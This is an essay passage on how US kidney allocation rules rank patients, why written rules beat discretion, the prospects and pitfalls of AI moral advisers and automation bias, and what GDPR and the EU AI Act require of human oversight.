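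Points only rank patients within a class, and the classes come first. For the best fifth of kidneys, the first classes include patients who can accept almost no donor, previous living donors, people who joined the list as children, and medically urgent patients. Further down come the 20% of adults whom OPTN expects to live longest after a transplant. For an adult over 25 who is on dialysis, has no diabetes and has never had a transplant, the survival score is

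0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

A lower score means longer expected survival. If patients A and B fit this description and have been on dialysis for as long as they have waited, their results are:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of age | 0.47 | 1.65 |
| Contribution of dialysis | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Survival score | 0.69 | 2.26 |
| Points for waiting | 1 | 6 |

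A would fall well within the top 20% and B would not. So A ranks above B for the best kidneys but below B for ordinary ones, for which patients are ranked by points. (If A's antibodies ruled out 90% of donors, A would gain 6.71 points and rank above B for ordinary kidneys too.) The two conscientious surgeons who disagreed about A and B would each get the ranking they wanted for some of the kidneys.

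This compromise was deliberate. In a question-and-answer sheet, the American Society of Transplantation explained that the 20% cut-off was a starting point for matching long-lasting kidneys with patients likely to live long (AST, 2014). Simulations had predicted that it would add many years of life while still taking waiting time into account.

The compromise also contains choices that are easy to miss. The survival score predicts how long a patient will live with a transplant, not how many years the transplant adds. B's years on dialysis earn points but also worsen B's survival score. If two patients in a class have equal points, the one who registered first ranks higher, even if only by an hour. This is a reasonable way to settle close cases because everyone knows the rule in advance and nobody can bend it for a friend, though it would be a poor measure of whose claim is stronger.

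### Who makes the rules and who changes them

Federal regulations require OPTN's board to develop policies for "equitable allocation". eCFR's *Allocation of organs* lists sound medical judgement and the best use of donated organs among the standards. The kidney committee sponsored the survival rule, which OPTN (2013) announced in a policy notice. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, describes the usual procedure in *Modernization in Action* (2025). A committee drafts a proposal, the public comments on it, and the board votes.

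The rules have contained serious mistakes. Many hospitals used to estimate kidney function with an equation that gave Black patients a better result than other patients with the same blood test. Black patients therefore looked healthier than they were, and some began to collect waiting time later than they should have. OPTN required a race-neutral calculation from July 2022, and in January 2023 it began correcting the waiting times of patients already affected. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that researchers linked this correction to more transplants among Black patients. HRSA's *Policies*, a log of rule changes, records that OPTN also removed race from the donor-quality score in 2024.

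A mechanical rule repeats such a mistake for every patient it affects. But because the equation was written down, critics could point to it and hospitals could work out how much waiting time each patient had lost, which nobody could have done with a surgeon's vague impression.

People also stop following rules. The *New York Times* reported in February 2025 that organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, had skipped patients on the list in nearly 20% of the previous year's transplants from dead donors. The organisations say they sometimes have to do this to place an organ before it spoils. In July 2025 HRSA told OPTN to address the skipping first and pause new work on continuous distribution, a method that replaces the separate classes with a single combined score. HRSA representatives told OPTN's patient affairs committee that lungs have been allocated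 this way since March 2023 (OPTN, 2025). A member of the kidney committee was disappointed by the pause and thought both kinds of work could continue together (OPTN, 2025).

In a February 2026 letter, patient groups including the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that someone appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice, and asked why. In June, OPTN (2026) told its board that it was still building tools to show out-of-sequence offers by organ.

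So the American rules show that people can settle a contested question of values in public and let a procedure apply the answer. The settlement is temporary, and it needs an institution that can detect violations and explain any changes it makes. It doesn't require everyone to agree about the underlying principles, so people can act without waiting for philosophers to agree.

### Equal treatment and the cost of it

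The main argument for a rule is that people decide similar cases so differently. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases, so any differences in their sentences came from the judges. They unanimously chose prison in only three cases. In one fraud case the average sentence was eight and a half years and the longest was life. Real asylum decisions show a similar pattern. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in 2007 that one judge in an immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%.

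Doctors differ too, where the US kidney rules leave them free to decide. Hospitals choose whom to put on their waiting lists, and even a perfectly equal ranking does not help patients who are never listed. Hospitals also decide whether to accept a kidney for the patient at the top. In ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain says that some patients get a transplant about 16 times as fast at one centre as at another. Some of this reflects skill, since certain surgeons have more experience with kidneys that are hard to transplant, but a patient whom one hospital rejects can sometimes do well at another.

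A's missed dialysis sessions would matter at this stage. The points formula doesn't include them, but a hospital that thinks A is unreliable can refuse to list A. The computer would then rank the listed patients correctly, but A would not be among them.

Discretion also does some good that rules prevent. Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who had to sentence a man for robbing a taxi driver with a toy gun. He had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him work during the day to support them. He served the sentence and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and resigned.

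Forer's sentence was probably wiser than the rule. But a similar man sentenced by a less imaginative judge would have gone to prison for longer for no good reason. Her decision could have helped both men if she had written down what justified it and the courts had turned that into an exception. OPTN treats medical urgency in roughly this way. A surgeon and a kidney specialist must both certify that the patient has run out of the usual ways to receive dialysis, and submit their evidence. The kidney committee later reviews the use of the medically urgent status.

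### Software that predicts, and software that lists options

A system that only predicts leaves the weighing to people. Formulas often forecast at least as well as professionals, so prediction is the easiest part of the decision to hand over. It can help those who write the rules as well as those who apply them. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of organ allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. This let them test thousands of possible kidney policies, and they built a website where OPTN committee members could explore the results. Before voting to give more weight to waiting time, a member can see how many years of life the simulations predict would be lost.

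Prediction fails when people treat the forecast as the decision. If a hospital's screen shows "expected survival: 30 years" in large type and the waiting time in a footnote, many officials will choose A without deciding that survival matters more than waiting time. Choosing what to predict is also still a moral decision, as the software that used costs to measure illness showed.

A system that lists acceptable options and flags hard cases makes it clearer when it cannot rank A against B, but it leaves the choice to whoever is on duty. Two officials who receive the same shortlist may choose differently, perhaps because one of them likes A, so decisions again vary between people when the stakes are high and the reasons are close. A hospital can avoid most of this variation by settling its policy for close cases beforehand.

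### A model of the surgeon's better judgement

Another arrangement has software propose a verdict and a person confirm it. The most fully worked-out proposal for kidneys comes from the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. after a car crash killed a donor. He had a few minutes to choose among his patients, was still groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. They want software to tell such a surgeon what he would think if he were well informed, clear-headed and impartial. Their method has these steps:

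1. Gather features. Researchers ask the public, doctors and administrators what should influence who gets a kidney, and also what should not.
2. Edit and test the list. They merge duplicates, clear up vague answers and add features that philosophers have proposed, then ask new people whether the list is right. In early surveys nearly everyone rejected race, religion and wealth and accepted urgency, waiting time and the chance of success. People disagreed about criminal records and dependants.
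3. Create conflicts. Each participant chooses between patients when one feature favours the first and another favours the second. They can also flip a coin.
4. Model the choices. A program learns which features actually drive each person's answers and how the features interact. Five children might count in a patient's favour, for example, unless the patient had abused them.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.
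6. Aggregate the individual models if the hospital wants a group's view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open which way of combining them is best.

The correction step is the most original. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose patient A when they see only ages and waiting times, but only 45 of a similar 100 choose A after reading what six years of dialysis is like. If people agree that this information is relevant, the program can shift its prediction for those who never read it. Researchers can detect confusion by showing three features of each patient, then six, then nine, and checking whether a participant suddenly gives one feature far more weight. They can reduce bias by hiding race and checking for stand-ins such as postcodes.

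The surgeon would still decide. If the model's answer matched his, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague. A match with a model of himself is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. The model could correct for tiredness, but if he has always undervalued waiting time, it would probably have learned to do the same.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) criticise Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's proposal for a similar adviser, which applies values its user enters. They argue that there is no bias-free moment at which people could report their "true" values. People rebuild their values to suit each situation, which Liu and colleagues think is often useful. On this view, a program that smooths out a person's changing answers may remove good judgement along with error.

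Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are less exposed to this than their rivals, because they infer values from many choices and expect features to interact. But they concede that confusion is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. The participants in the kidney interviews who changed their minds while talking could be examples of either. Someone also has to choose which facts count as "informing" people. A film about a patient on dialysis and a table of survival rates are both accurate, but they could push answers in opposite directions. The method also removes only the biases that people recognise as biases, so it would leave in place a prejudice that most participants defend. When the two described these corrections, they had still mostly only planned them.

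### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The arrangement also depends on the surgeon noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating they believed came from AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

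Moral advice has a similar effect. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) had people read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The chatbot had argued for both sides on different occasions, and readers' judgements moved towards whichever answer they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, which suggests that many did not notice its influence and so could hardly correct for it.

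People also often override an algorithm when they should defer to it. The bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations mostly made the decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was already better than the AI, which suggests that people need some skill to know when to defer.

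In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI by making people think before they accepted its suggestion, for example by committing to an answer first. Participants liked these designs least. If a hospital only has an official confirm the software's verdict, it mostly gains someone to blame. It could also require the official to record a choice and a reason before seeing the verdict, and occasionally insert a case with a planted error to find out whether anyone objects.

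### Skills that people stop using

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the age of artificially intelligent algorithms*, worry that calculation will replace human judgement while people believe they are still in control. Some philosophers who follow Aristotle fear, more specifically, that if people acquire practical judgement by making decisions, every decision they hand over is lost practice. Many adults weigh competing considerations when they decide on loans, hiring or sentencing, and someone who stops doing this at work may also become worse at it at home. This could happen even if the machine's decisions were fairer than theirs.

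The best evidence so far gives some reason for concern about such dangers, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call them "overblown". A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. It also measured a visual skill, and nobody seems to have tested in the same way whether people's moral judgement declines after they start using AI.

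It would be wrong to give B a worse decision so that a surgeon can stay in practice. But officials can practise without harming anyone by deciding old cases before they learn what the rule or the software recommended, and then arguing about the differences. In a service that relies on a public rule, the people who revise the rule need this practice most, because they do much of the weighing for everyone else.

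### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data, and generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

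A hospital cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a kidney score that officials always confirm. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed.

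Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Developers must also help the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias, an unusual requirement in a law. These requirements were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as deciding who qualifies for public healthcare. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

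The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a points table like OPTN's would probably fall outside it. Article 22 makes no such distinction. Neither law guarantees that the overseer will do the job well, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were free to reject any suggestion.

### Dividing up the kidney decision

Letting software decide alone has advantages when a kidney is deteriorating and the surgeon is tired. In a sense the American system already does this, since no official reviews the order of the list before the first offer goes out. That is acceptable because the computer applies a narrow, published rule, and people can act before and after it does. A trained network that picked a patient from whole medical records would be as fast, but a hidden fault could affect every hospital that used it, and B's family could not look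 up the rule.

The kidney decision could be divided like this:

| Part of the decision | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what counts, and how much | A public body, after hearing from patients, donors and doctors |
| Forecasting survival | Software, with regular checks of its accuracy and its target |
| Finding out why A missed dialysis | A person, whom software can alert |
| Ranking patients under the rule | Software |
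| Settling close cases | Software, using a policy that the public body chose beforehand |
| Making exceptions | Two people, who give written reasons that others review |
| Explaining the result to B | An official who knows the rule and is willing to defend it |

The division would change if the evidence changed. A hospital could let software telephone A once tests showed that it asked the right questions and interpreted the answers correctly. Deciding how much a year of waiting should count is harder to hand over, because better test results would not settle who has the right to decide that for everyone on the list.

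Suppose one of the best kidneys arrives tonight. The software ranks A above B. A nurse has already seen the eight missed sessions on A's record, phoned, and learned about the sick child. A gets the kidney. In the morning the official tells B that this kidney went to someone likely to live longer with it, and that the next ordinary one will probably go to whoever has waited longest. The official also explains how B can object to the rule.
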